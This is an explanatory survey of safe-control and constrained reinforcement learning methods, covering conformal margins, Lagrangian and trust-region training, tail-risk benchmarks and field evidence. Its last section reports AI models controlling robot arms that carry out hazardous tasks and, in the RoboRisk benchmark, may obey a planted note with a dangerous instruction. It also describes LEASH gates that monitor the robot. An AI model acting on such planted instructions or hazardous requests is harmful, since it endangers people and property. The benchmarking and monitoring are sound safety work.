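Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, estimate how quickly a system's chance of staying safe declines. Under a fixed policy and some mild conditions, the probability of still being safe after t steps from state x approaches

c · φ(x) · γ^t

where c is a constant. The number γ is the same for every starting state. If it is 0.999, the chance of having stayed safe halves about every 693 steps. The function φ compares starting states. If φ is twice as large 60 m from the wall as it is 30 m away, a car that starts at 60 m is twice as likely to complete a long run. In mathematical terms, γ and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that advances the safety probability by one step.

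A neural network learns both from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics. It assigns a value to each state and action, and training pushes the value after each step towards γ times the value before it, with zero after a failure.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any. The data were 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the arm carried out the one with the tenth-highest safety value. In 20 trials, this was safer than using the same policy alone or a policy trained only on the successes. Choosing the action with the highest value worked less well, because the network's values are unreliable for actions unlike those in the data.

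The method doesn't give a statistical guarantee because the learned γ is an estimate with no stated error bound. A separate set of test runs could supply one, but even 20 trials without a failure would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 14 per cent. Training also requires some failures, which are acceptable in a task with almonds but much less acceptable with cars.

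### When use stops resembling testing

A statistical guarantee can fail completely when conditions change, even if the calibration was perfect. The controller itself may cause the change, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. For example, a designer records how pedestrians behave around a car with no safety margin, then adds a margin calculated from the recordings. The car now drives differently, so the pedestrians react differently and the recordings no longer describe their behavior.

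*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a margin makes a safe system certain to fail. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The designer's model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u, so the input moves x in the opposite direction from what the designer expects. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which increases x, so every calibration run is safe.

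The model's error in these runs is (2 + x)·0.3, and in 90 per cent of them it never exceeds 1.34. The designer uses this figure as the error bound in a barrier filter. To protect against an error that large, the filter applies an input of at least 0.84 in the direction that is safe according to the model. The true system moves the other way, and x falls below zero in every run. The error now also exceeds 1.34 in every run, because it grows with the input.

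A calibrated margin can be invalid without causing crashes, so a crash-free record is weak evidence that the margin is valid. In the 2025 car and pedestrian study, tubes calibrated once, before the car's policy changed, later contained almost none of the pedestrians' paths. In the 2026 paper, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 obstacles, and a margin calibrated once covered the model error in only 67 per cent of runs, against a target of 90 per cent. The robot still hit no obstacles, presumably because the filter was cautious in other ways.

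An adversary who can choose the starting state is the extreme case. About 0.02 per cent of the states that Lin and Bansal sampled led to a collision, so a random start rarely would, but an adversary could pick one of these states every time. A statistical guarantee gives no protection against this, whereas a worst-case guarantee covers any choice within its assumed limits.

### What the repairs recover

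If the designer can limit how much a policy change affects the scores, the tube can be widened in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this in both papers. After each round of runs they compute the new quantile q and then choose the next radius r′ so that

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

where r is the present radius and κ limits how much the score can change for each metre of change in the radius. In a simulation with six drones, the first radius was 8 m, the first quantile was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The smallest radius that satisfies the condition is then 3.82 m. After five rounds it was down to about 1 m. In the maze, the same method raised coverage from 67 to 99.8 per cent.

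Each update keeps the same kind of guarantee, with a stated failure rate and confidence. But κ depends on Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy, so the method loses the main advantage of testing, which is that it doesn't require such knowledge. The theoretical upper bound on the effect of a policy change also grows exponentially with the length of the run. The designer can estimate this bound from data instead, but this has the same difficulties as estimating any Lipschitz constant. In the pedestrian study, the first radius must also already be safe.

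Reweighting avoids the Lipschitz constants if the designer knows how the conditions have changed. If 2 per cent of the test runs were on ice and 10 per cent of later runs will be, each icy test run counts five times and each of the others about 0.92 times. Reweighting cannot help if the tests included no ice. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a policy that keeps learning, and gives a limit on its risk that holds with high probability if the designer can quantify the shift.

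That condition is hard to meet for a whole run, because the weights multiply. If a new policy makes each of 100 successive actions 10 per cent more likely than the old one did, the run becomes almost 14,000 times as likely, and a single recorded run can outweigh all the others. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these methods have seen limited practical use because such ratios are difficult to evaluate. In its method, the designer adjusts the ratio between the old and the new policy, so the learner may depart from the tested policy only as far as the calibration data support.

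Adaptive conformal prediction works without knowledge of the shift. For a target miss rate of 10 per cent, a simple version widens the tube by 0.9 m after every miss and narrows it by 0.1 m after every hit. Over T runs, the radius changes by (misses − 0.1 · T) metres. If the errors are bounded, so that the radius stays within 10 m of its starting value, 1,000 runs contain between 90 and 110 misses. This holds for any sequence of runs, even one chosen by an adversary.

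The drawback is that the guarantee no longer applies to any particular run. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, for a recent method of this type, the guarantee covers only the long-run average of misses. In this example, the first 11 runs could all be misses, and a car that crashes on the first run may be too damaged to complete the other 999.

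## Limits on average harm in constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a safety limit into training, whereas test runs can only show how often a finished controller fails. The limit applies to the average harm per run, so the agent needs no model of the dynamics.

### The budget and what it permits

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, apart from chance. At each step the agent receives a reward and a separate cost, which is zero in safe conditions and positive otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is

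maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. The theory usually discounts later rewards and costs, while benchmarks tend to report plain totals. The dynamics can be random, nonlinear or full of sudden contacts, provided that the agent can sample runs, and the policy can be any neural network.

A common benchmark setting limits the average cost per run to d = 25, where each run has 1,000 steps and each step in violation has a cost of 1. A policy just meets this limit if it violates the constraint at 25 steps of every run. It also just meets the limit if it violates the constraint at 250 steps of one run in ten, or at every step of one run in 40, and never in the other runs.

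For the stopping car, let the cost be 1 for each tenth of a second spent beyond the line. The budget permits a policy that overshoots the line in every run and takes 2.5 seconds to back up. It also permits a policy with the same average cost that stops correctly nine times out of ten and spends 25 seconds beyond the line the tenth time. If a crash ends the run, the budget is even weaker, because each crash adds only 1 to the cost, so the car may crash in every run.

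Setting the limit d to zero turns the limit on average harm into a hard constraint, because harm that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. But no finite number of runs can confirm that the average is exactly zero, and the main theorem behind the training methods requires that some policy keep the average strictly below d, which is impossible when d is zero.

### A price on violations

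The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ, called the multiplier. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

and after each round of training the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With α = 0.01, a cost limit of 25 and an average cost of 75, λ rises by 0.5 per update. It keeps rising while the average cost is above 25 and falls when the average cost is below 25.

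Choosing a fixed penalty weight in advance is difficult. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. At a weight of 1, the penalty did little to keep the robot in the zone, and at a weight of 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, there is a penalty weight λ at which the best penalised value equals the best reward achievable within the limit. Suppose the limit d on average harm is 25, and a fast policy earns a reward of 10 with a harm of 50, while a slow one earns 6 with no harm. Using each in half the runs earns 8 on average and meets the limit exactly. At λ = 0.08, the penalised value is also 8 for both policies: 10 − 0.08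 × (50 − 25) for the fast one and 6 − 0.08 × (0 − 25) for the slow one. The proof uses the fact that total reward and total harm are both linear in the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. No policy can do so when d = 0, so the theorem does not apply in that case.

The theorem does not ensure that the agent finds a policy within the budget. In the example, the fast policy is best when the multiplier is below 0.08 and the slow one is best when it is above, so an agent that keeps adjusting the multiplier can swing between the two. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain such swings using control theory. The multiplier adds up past excesses over the budget, so it peaks just as the cost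 returns to the budget, and the cost then falls too far. They add two terms to the multiplier, one for the present excess and one for how fast it is growing, which damps the swings.

The theorem can also fail when the dynamics are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within an interval and plans for the worst case. The best penalised value exceeds the best value achievable under the limit, however heavily harm is penalised. The gap closes when the probability is known exactly.

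### A limit on each update

Even when the Lagrangian method ends with a safe policy, earlier policies may exceed the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy during training close to the limit. The difficulty is that the agent has data only from its present policy, and a new policy may visit different states. CPO therefore allows only small changes. Each update maximises the estimated reward subject to two conditions:

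- The present policy's cost, plus the estimated change in cost, is at most d.
- The new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. To find ε, compare the expected future cost of the new policy's action with that of the old policy's action in each state, and take the largest difference.

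The bound requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 · ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so with a limit of 25 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.05. But ε reaches 1 if the new policy adds one expected step of violation in even a single state. With ε = 1, limiting the overshoot to 1 would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and training would make almost no progress.

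The theorem also assumes that the update has a solution, that the algorithm finds it exactly and that the averages in it are exact. In practice, the algorithm estimates the averages from sampled runs and replaces the cost with a linear approximation. When an update leaves the policy too far over the cost limit, a recovery step reduces the cost and ignores the reward. The bound therefore covers an idealised update, and only experiments can show how well the implemented version keeps to the limit. In the 2017 experiments it kept closely to the limit, while a Lagrangian method sometimes exceeded it by a wide margin during training.

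Later methods keep the same structure. C-TRPO (2025), for example, builds the limit into its measure of distance between policies, according to *CSPO* (2026), and has a recovery step for policies that exceed the budget.

### Average cost on benchmarks

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, the first widely used benchmark, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its 18 main environments place simulated robots among hazards in a layout that changes with every run. They recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final reward and cost. They were surprised to find that CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark's successor and compares 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

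Faster simulators now allow much longer training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained seven safe-learning methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each training run had 500 million steps, with ten random seeds per setting. They call a method safe in a setting if its final average cost is below 25:

| Method | How it handles cost | Safe settings, out of 24 | Settings with the highest reward among safe methods |
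|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian with the extra terms of Stooke and colleagues | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |

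The plain Lagrangian method met the limit on average harm in almost every setting, which is a good result for a method that uses no knowledge of the dynamics. Meeting the limit often reduced its reward, while P3O earned more reward but exceeded the limit in seven settings. When the agents learned from camera images, the constrained methods no longer met the limit reliably, and no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

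Final averages also leave out violations during training. On a task where a humanoid must keep below a speed limit, every method in the training comparison except FOCOPS exceeded the budget before reaching a safe final policy. P3O's average excess during training was larger than the budget itself. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOPID violated the budget less than PPOLag on every task where either violated it, as it was designed to. But even perfect compliance with the budget would allow a lot of harm. A car that trained for 500 million steps with an average cost of exactly 25 per 1,000 steps would spend 12.5 million steps, or about two weeks, beyond the line.

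Other tasks give worse results. *SafeExplorer* (2026) counts each fall as 1 unit of harm and sets the limit at 0.05. Two constrained solvers stayed within the limit on a simulated runner for which safety is easy, but not on two four-legged robots, where harm reached 19 times the limit. If the limit is per run, as is usual, about 95 per cent of runs at that level ended in a fall.

### The worst runs

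Most benchmarks report only average cost, which hides how violations are spread across runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy 100 times and also averaged the cost of the ten worst runs. This measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10 per cent. The budget was 25, and most results come from three training runs of a million steps:

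| Method | Task | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Reach goals among hazards | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| CPO | The same | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | The same, harder version | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| OQ-SAC, their own method | Push a box among hazards | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| OQ-SAC | Run below a speed limit | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In most of these cases, the average over all runs also exceeded the budget. The box-pushing policy met the average limit, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs, much like the policy that spends 250 steps in violation in every tenth run.

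These averages are much worse than those in *CRAX*, but the tasks are different and the amount of training differs by a factor of 500. *CRAX* does not report the worst runs, so it is unclear whether longer training also improves them.

One remedy is to limit average violations over the worst runs instead of over all runs. A limit of 25 on the average over the worst tenth rules out 250 violations in every tenth run. It still permits 25 in every run, or 250 in one run in 100 and none in the rest. If fewer than a tenth of runs have any violations, the average over the worst tenth is ten times the overall average, so the limit is equivalent to an overall average limit of 2.5.

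Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on navigation among dense hazards, including a penalty weight that responded to the worst recent runs and a model of the whole cost distribution. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero while the cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. On tasks that required running below a speed limit, their method met the tail limit on every seed in three cases out of four. Simpler variants did as well on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them, and so did ordinary Lagrangian methods with lower budgets, though with only one seed each.

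Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a learner can control the tail only if runs that are both safe and rewarding are common. A runner can always slow down slightly, but a robot among dense hazards may have no safe route it can follow reliably. They present this as an observed pattern, since every success was in running and every failure in navigation.

Estimating a tail is also harder than estimating an average because fewer runs fall in it. The worst 1 per cent of 100 runs is a single run. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, avoid such small samples by training five networks to predict future cost and penalising actions for which the predictions differ. In 175 training runs across five tasks and seven methods, no other method had both a higher average reward and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. But the five predictions can match and still be wrong, and Hou and colleagues state that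 the penalty provides no safety guarantee.

### Limits on single runs and single states

Other methods try to enforce a limit on every run or in every state. Sauté RL (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. It aims to keep every run within the budget with probability one, but the version in *CRAX* met even the average limit in only 6 of 24 settings.

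Learned safety critics are networks that estimate the future cost of an action. Zhao and colleagues describe Conservative Safety Critics, in which the agent draws new actions until the critic's estimate is below a threshold. The critic is trained to overestimate cost. Another method, Unrolling Safety Layer, adjusts the proposed action step by step to lower the estimate. After training, it had zero violations on several benchmarks, but a formal guarantee would require a perfect critic. The critic also learns what is dangerous mainly from the agent's dangerous experiences.

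*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) extends the trust-region approach to limits that hold at each state with high probability. As with CPO, the theorem applies to an idealised update. Approximation errors can break the constraint in practice, so the algorithm needs a recovery step and a check after each update.

Theorists have also begun counting violations during learning more strictly. If the limit on average cost is 25, a policy that averages 50 followed by one that averages zero can appear to meet it, because their mean is 25. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counts only each policy's excess over the limit, here 25 for the first policy, so safe policies cannot offset unsafe ones. Its method uses a safety margin that shrinks over time to keep the total excess nearly constant as the number of runs grows. *Near-Optimal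 Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows the final policy a small violation, from strict feasibility, which allows none. Both papers limit the expected total cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still have individual runs far over it.

### The case for soft limits

With soft constraints, a controller still has a best available action when it cannot meet the hard constraint. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty also gives the solution to the hard-constrained problem whenever one exists. Control engineers call such a penalty exact. The stopping car example shows how large the penalty must be.

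Suppose the car is 50 m from the line at 20 m/s and must choose one constant deceleration u, up to 8 m/s². Harsh braking is uncomfortable, so the controller minimises ½u². The car stops after 200/u metres, so the gentlest safe choice is 4 m/s². The soft version minimises

½u² + ρ · max(0, 200/u − 50)

With ρ = 0.2, the car brakes at 3.4 m/s² and stops 8.5 m past the line. With any ρ of at least 0.32, it brakes at exactly 4 m/s² and stops at the line.

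The threshold 0.32 is the Lagrange multiplier λ* of the problem with the hard constraint. Let f be the discomfort, g the distance past the line and u* the best safe choice. In a convex problem with some slack, f(u) + λ*·g(u) is at least f(u*) for every u. If ρ is larger than λ*, f(u) + ρ·g(u) is above f(u*) for any u that crosses the line, so crossing is never optimal. A squared penalty lacks this property because it adds almost nothing for very small violations. With a weight of 0.5 on the squared distance, the car still stops 0.3 m past the line.

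From 20 m away, the car would need to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, but it can only manage 8 m/s², so the hard problem has no solution. With ρ = 3, the soft version brakes at the full 8 m/s² and the car stops 5 m past the line, the smallest overshoot possible. With ρ = 0.5, which was enough at 50 m, the car brakes at only 4.6 m/s² and stops 23 m past the line. The penalty weight ρ has to exceed the largest multiplier for any starting distance, which is 2.56 at 25 m. Calculating that multiplier requires knowing how well the car can brake, so an exact penalty still requires a model.

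The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues extends the argument to constrained reinforcement learning. With a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of average cost above 25, the fast policy above scores 7.5, the slow one 6 and the equal mixture 8, so the best choice is the mixture, which also meets the limit. But this penalty reproduces only the average limit, so it permits every uneven distribution of harm that the limit does. The problem of training a neural network is also not convex in the network's weights, so the agent may not find the best policy.

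An average limit suits harms that add up, such as brake wear or energy use across a fleet of cars. If one car wears out its brakes early and nine others wear theirs slowly, the owner's total bill can be the same as if all ten wore at the same rate. An average limit is less suited to collisions, because nine runs without a crash don't protect the passengers in a tenth run that has one.

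## How controllers with weak guarantees perform in practice

A controller with a weak guarantee may fail less often than one with a strong guarantee whose model is wrong. Researchers have to run both on the same task to find out. They make most such comparisons in simulators, where crashes do no damage. Evidence from real machines comes mainly from short hardware trials and from field records, which seldom have a control group.

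### Learners with and without a worst-case check

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same learning algorithms with and without a worst-case safety check. In their main task, a simulated drone with six state variables had to hover at a fixed point in random gusts. The check was a safety filter based on a safe set that they had computed beforehand for gusts within fixed limits. They compared three ways of enforcing the check:

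- Replacement swaps a rejected action for a random safe one, or for the action of a backup controller.
- Projection changes it to the nearest safe action, as barrier and predictive filters do.
- Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions in the first place.

Five algorithms were trained ten times each, and the results were tested in 30 flights. The table shows four of the algorithms, with random replacement and with projection. Rewards closer to zero are better.

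| Algorithm | Violation rate, no check | Reward, no check | Reward, replacement | Reward, projection | Actions changed, replacement | Actions changed, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |
| PPO, choosing from a fixed list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |

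Every protected agent had a violation rate of 0.00. The three unprotected agents with rates near 0.95 had evidently not learned to hover, so the check helped the protected agents learn the task as well as do it safely. The unprotected agent in the last row did learn to hover, and scored slightly higher than its protected versions in the table. But the unprotected agents broke the constraints during training. Also, 30 flights without a violation would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

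Projection intervened far more often than replacement. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection puts the action on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

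The three methods also differ in how much computation they need. Replacement with a backup controller needs only one safe action per step, however many actions there are. Masking a list of actions takes computation proportional to the list's length, because the program has to check each action. The safe set itself is harder to scale, because one part of preparing it for these checks takes too much computation when there are many state variables.

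The simulated gusts came from the same bounded set that the safety check assumed, so the experiment shows how useful a strong guarantee is when its model is right, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

### Wrong parameters and missed deadlines

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) tested controllers with wrong models in *safe-control-gym*. Their benchmark runs control methods and reinforcement learning on the same simulated tasks, which use a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions. They gave some controllers a model with parameters overestimated by 150 per cent, including a predictive controller that used a Gaussian process to learn the model's error from data.

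In one test, the drone had to follow a path that went outside its permitted region. A predictive controller that used an incorrect linear model and no learning violated the constraints. The predictive controller with a Gaussian process satisfied them and followed the path as far as they allowed. A reinforcement learning agent with a learned safety layer, which needs no prior model, also reduced violations but had difficulty following the path while satisfying every constraint. The controller without learning had the strongest theoretical guarantee of the three, but that guarantee applied only to a drone with different parameters.

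Even with a poor model, the controller with the Gaussian process needed much less data. Before it had learned anything, it performed as well as the reinforcement learning agents after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. On the cart, it also needed far fewer examples than the agent with the safety layer to stop breaking the constraints, although their final results were similar. An agent without the safety layer also improved but never matched them.

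*Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a similar combination on a real palm-sized drone, using Gaussian processes trained entirely in simulation. The drone satisfied its constraint throughout the test, though its tracking errors were larger than in simulation. Error bars from simulated data strictly describe only the simulated drone, so the test shows that the controller tolerated some mismatch between the simulated and real drones but does not confirm the probability in its guarantee.

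A controller with the right model can also fail by computing its commands too late. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) simulated a drone whose controller had to issue a command every 20 milliseconds. They measured how long predictive control took on real computers and replayed those delays in the simulation. Three of the four predictive configurations failed to finish the flight with delays from a desktop computer, and all four failed with delays from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Limiting the optimiser to 100 iterations per step eliminated missed deadlines in these tests.

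A trained neural network avoids most of this problem because it needs little computation at each step. On a real drone with tilting rotors, *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) measured a computation time of about 0.3 milliseconds per step for a learned policy. Predictive control usually finished within its limit of 10 milliseconds but occasionally exceeded it. The learned policy reached a sequence of target positions and angles in all three repetitions of the test, but three repetitions are far too few to give a useful bound on its failure rate.

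### How unequal tuning distorts comparisons

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that unfair comparisons produced much of the advantage that many researchers believe reinforcement learning has over older methods for controlling fast drones. They compared reinforcement learning with a geometric controller, which calculates thrust and torque from errors in position and orientation, using a fixed formula that engineers can analyse. In earlier comparisons, researchers usually trained the learning agent on the score they later reported, but tuned the geometric controller by hand for gentler flying. They also often gave only the agent information about the path ahead. In the paper's survey, four earlier papers on reinforcement learning had included a geometric controller, and none had tuned it for the score.

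Kunapuli and colleagues compared a geometric controller with a learned policy, giving both the same objective, kinds of path and advance information. They used an automatic search to set the geometric controller's eight gains. The two then performed about equally well in most tests, but the geometric controller settled closer to the target and the learned policy recovered faster from a bad starting position. The results therefore favour the geometric controller in slow flight and the learned policy in agile flight.

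Tuning also affects comparisons between methods that involve no learning. When Dao and colleagues gave each of four classical controllers the same number of tuning attempts, one moved from last place to first. Its lead in a later test depended partly on a wider search range for one of its settings. These studies measured tracking error rather than crashes, but the same problem affects safety comparisons. A safety filter that performs badly with a poorly chosen margin may do well with a better one, so poor results from a single untuned version are weak evidence against strong guarantees.

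### Training in many simulators at once

Most learned controllers for fast or complicated robots train in simulation. Schoellig and colleagues credit good synthetic data and massively parallel computing with extending reinforcement learning to systems with many variables and abrupt changes in their motion. The real robot never moves exactly like the simulated one, though. Domain randomisation is the usual remedy. The program changes the simulator's physical parameters at random from run to run, and the agent learns a single policy for all of them. If θ stands for the parameters and p for their distribution, the agent maximises

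E over θ drawn from p of J(π, θ)

where J(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters θ. A worst-case method would instead maximise the lowest value of J over all permitted θ.

Suppose each simulated road allows the car a maximum deceleration drawn uniformly between 2 and 8 m/s², and the agent chooses where to start braking from 20 m/s. If it brakes 50 m before the line, it crashes on every road that allows less than 4 m/s², which is a third of them. A worst-case design would brake 100 m before the line and never crash. What the agent learns depends on the penalty for a crash. If it loses 1 point for each metre of earlier braking and 120 for a crash, it gets the best average score by braking at 63 m and crashing on 19 per cent of the roads. If the crash penalty is 300 points or more, the best choice is 100 m, as in the worst-case design.

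A policy with memory can do better than either by braking hard for half a second at 100 m, measuring the grip and adapting. On a road that allows 8 m/s², this slows the car to 16 m/s over 9 m, and the policy can then release the brake until the car is 16 m from the line. The game between control and disturbance rules this out because the grip might fall a moment later. The agent learns to do it because the simulator keeps the grip constant during each run. If the last 10 m of a real road are ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car crosses the line at almost 12 m/s.

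In experiments, robustness also depends on what the designer randomises. Yuan and colleagues varied the pole's length during training, and the agent then handled unfamiliar lengths better. Another agent, trained against an adversary that disturbed its inputs, was robust to input noise but less robust to changes in the pole. The two controllers with prior models handled a wrong pole length better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but did not handle input noise any better.

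*ControlHarbor* (2026) reports equally mixed results for walking. In this simulated benchmark, language models write a controller as program code, and new random test runs check whether it meets the requirements. On one task that demanded robustness, two of nine sessions produced controllers that passed all the tests. These controllers used SIMBICON, an older walking method that switches between a few target poses and corrects the leg positions for balance. A reinforcement learning agent trained with randomised physics and pushes did not pass. But a second agent, trained with extra noise and delay, withstood a 100-newton push, which none of the controllers from the nine sessions did.

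The language models' controllers were also fragile outside the conditions they were written for. In three of nine sessions with a simulated humanoid, the controller covered the required distance and earned at least 90 per cent of the reward of a trained reference policy. All three controllers failed when the benchmark weakened the robot's motors.

Papers on real robots report successes more often than failure rates. CBF-RL, for example, gives no failure rate for its humanoid. In drone racing, a policy reached champion level in 2023, showing that a controller without a safety proof can fly at the drone's limits. However, races reward speed, and a pilot who sometimes crashes can still win a series.

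Manipulation is harder to simulate when success depends on sustained contact, as in grinding a surface or pushing a peg into a hole. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the forces change abruptly when an object starts to touch or slide, and that accurate models are hard to obtain. Recordings of failures and near misses are also scarce. A common compromise is to let the learned part choose a target force or stiffness while a conventional controller drives the motors and limits the force. If a cable can withstand 5 newtons, the controller keeps the force below that whatever the learned part requests, provided that the force sensor and the controller work.

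### What field records can show

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is a real-world example of strong protection around an unrestricted controller. It works like a shield, with a fixed recovery manoeuvre as its backup policy, and it rescued an unconscious student pilot in 2016.

But the system does not learn, and its model came from extensive testing of the aircraft, so it provides no evidence about filters whose models come from a few minutes of data. One rescue is also not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require knowing how many times an aircraft needed rescuing.

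Driverless taxis depend heavily on learned components, and nobody has a formula for what other drivers will do, so the main evidence that the whole system is safe is its number of crashes per mile. A fair comparison with human drivers has to cover the same kinds of road, times of day and types of crash. People often settle minor collisions without telling the police, so a company that reports all of its own can look more dangerous than it is. Crash rates can also overstate the safety of a fleet that stays off icy roads.

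Measuring the rate of rare events takes a very large fleet. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower. Injury crashes are much more common, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. However, the software changes as the fleet accumulates miles, so a long record usually covers several versions of the controller, not just the current one.

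### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

In 2026, researchers began letting general-purpose AI models control robot arms directly. The model receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs each movement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that few studies measure the physical damage such robots do. In an earlier simulated benchmark of 750 tasks, even the most careful system refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions.

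*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are harmless, but the direct route is dangerous, such as when the robot must move a cup of water to a coaster on the far side of a laptop. In a third group, a danger arises during the task, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket as the robot lifts a dumbbell towards it. The remaining tasks test whether the robot ignores a planted note containing a dangerous instruction, and whether it remembers earlier facts, such as an allergy.

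They also developed LEASH, a set of three checks, or gates, around the model. The first checks the instruction before the robot starts, the second checks each proposed movement, and the third pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours. At each gate, a small, fast AI model uses the camera images to produce a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. The controlling model and the gates use the same 13 written safety rules.

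| Model | Harmful simulated runs, before and after | Safe successes in simulation, before and after | Harmful physical runs out of 13, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
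| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

Zhu and colleagues also counted potential harm, so these figures are not accident rates. For example, carrying milk over a power strip counted as harmful even if nothing spilled. The knives on the physical table were silicone, and the phone and power bank were unpowered.

Harm fell for every model, and the gates added little delay. For the two strongest OpenAI models, the average simulated run took 249 seconds instead of 245. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the models in the "before" runs also lacked the written rules. In simulation, the first gate blocked about half of the harmful instructions, and the models, which now had the rules, refused the rest.

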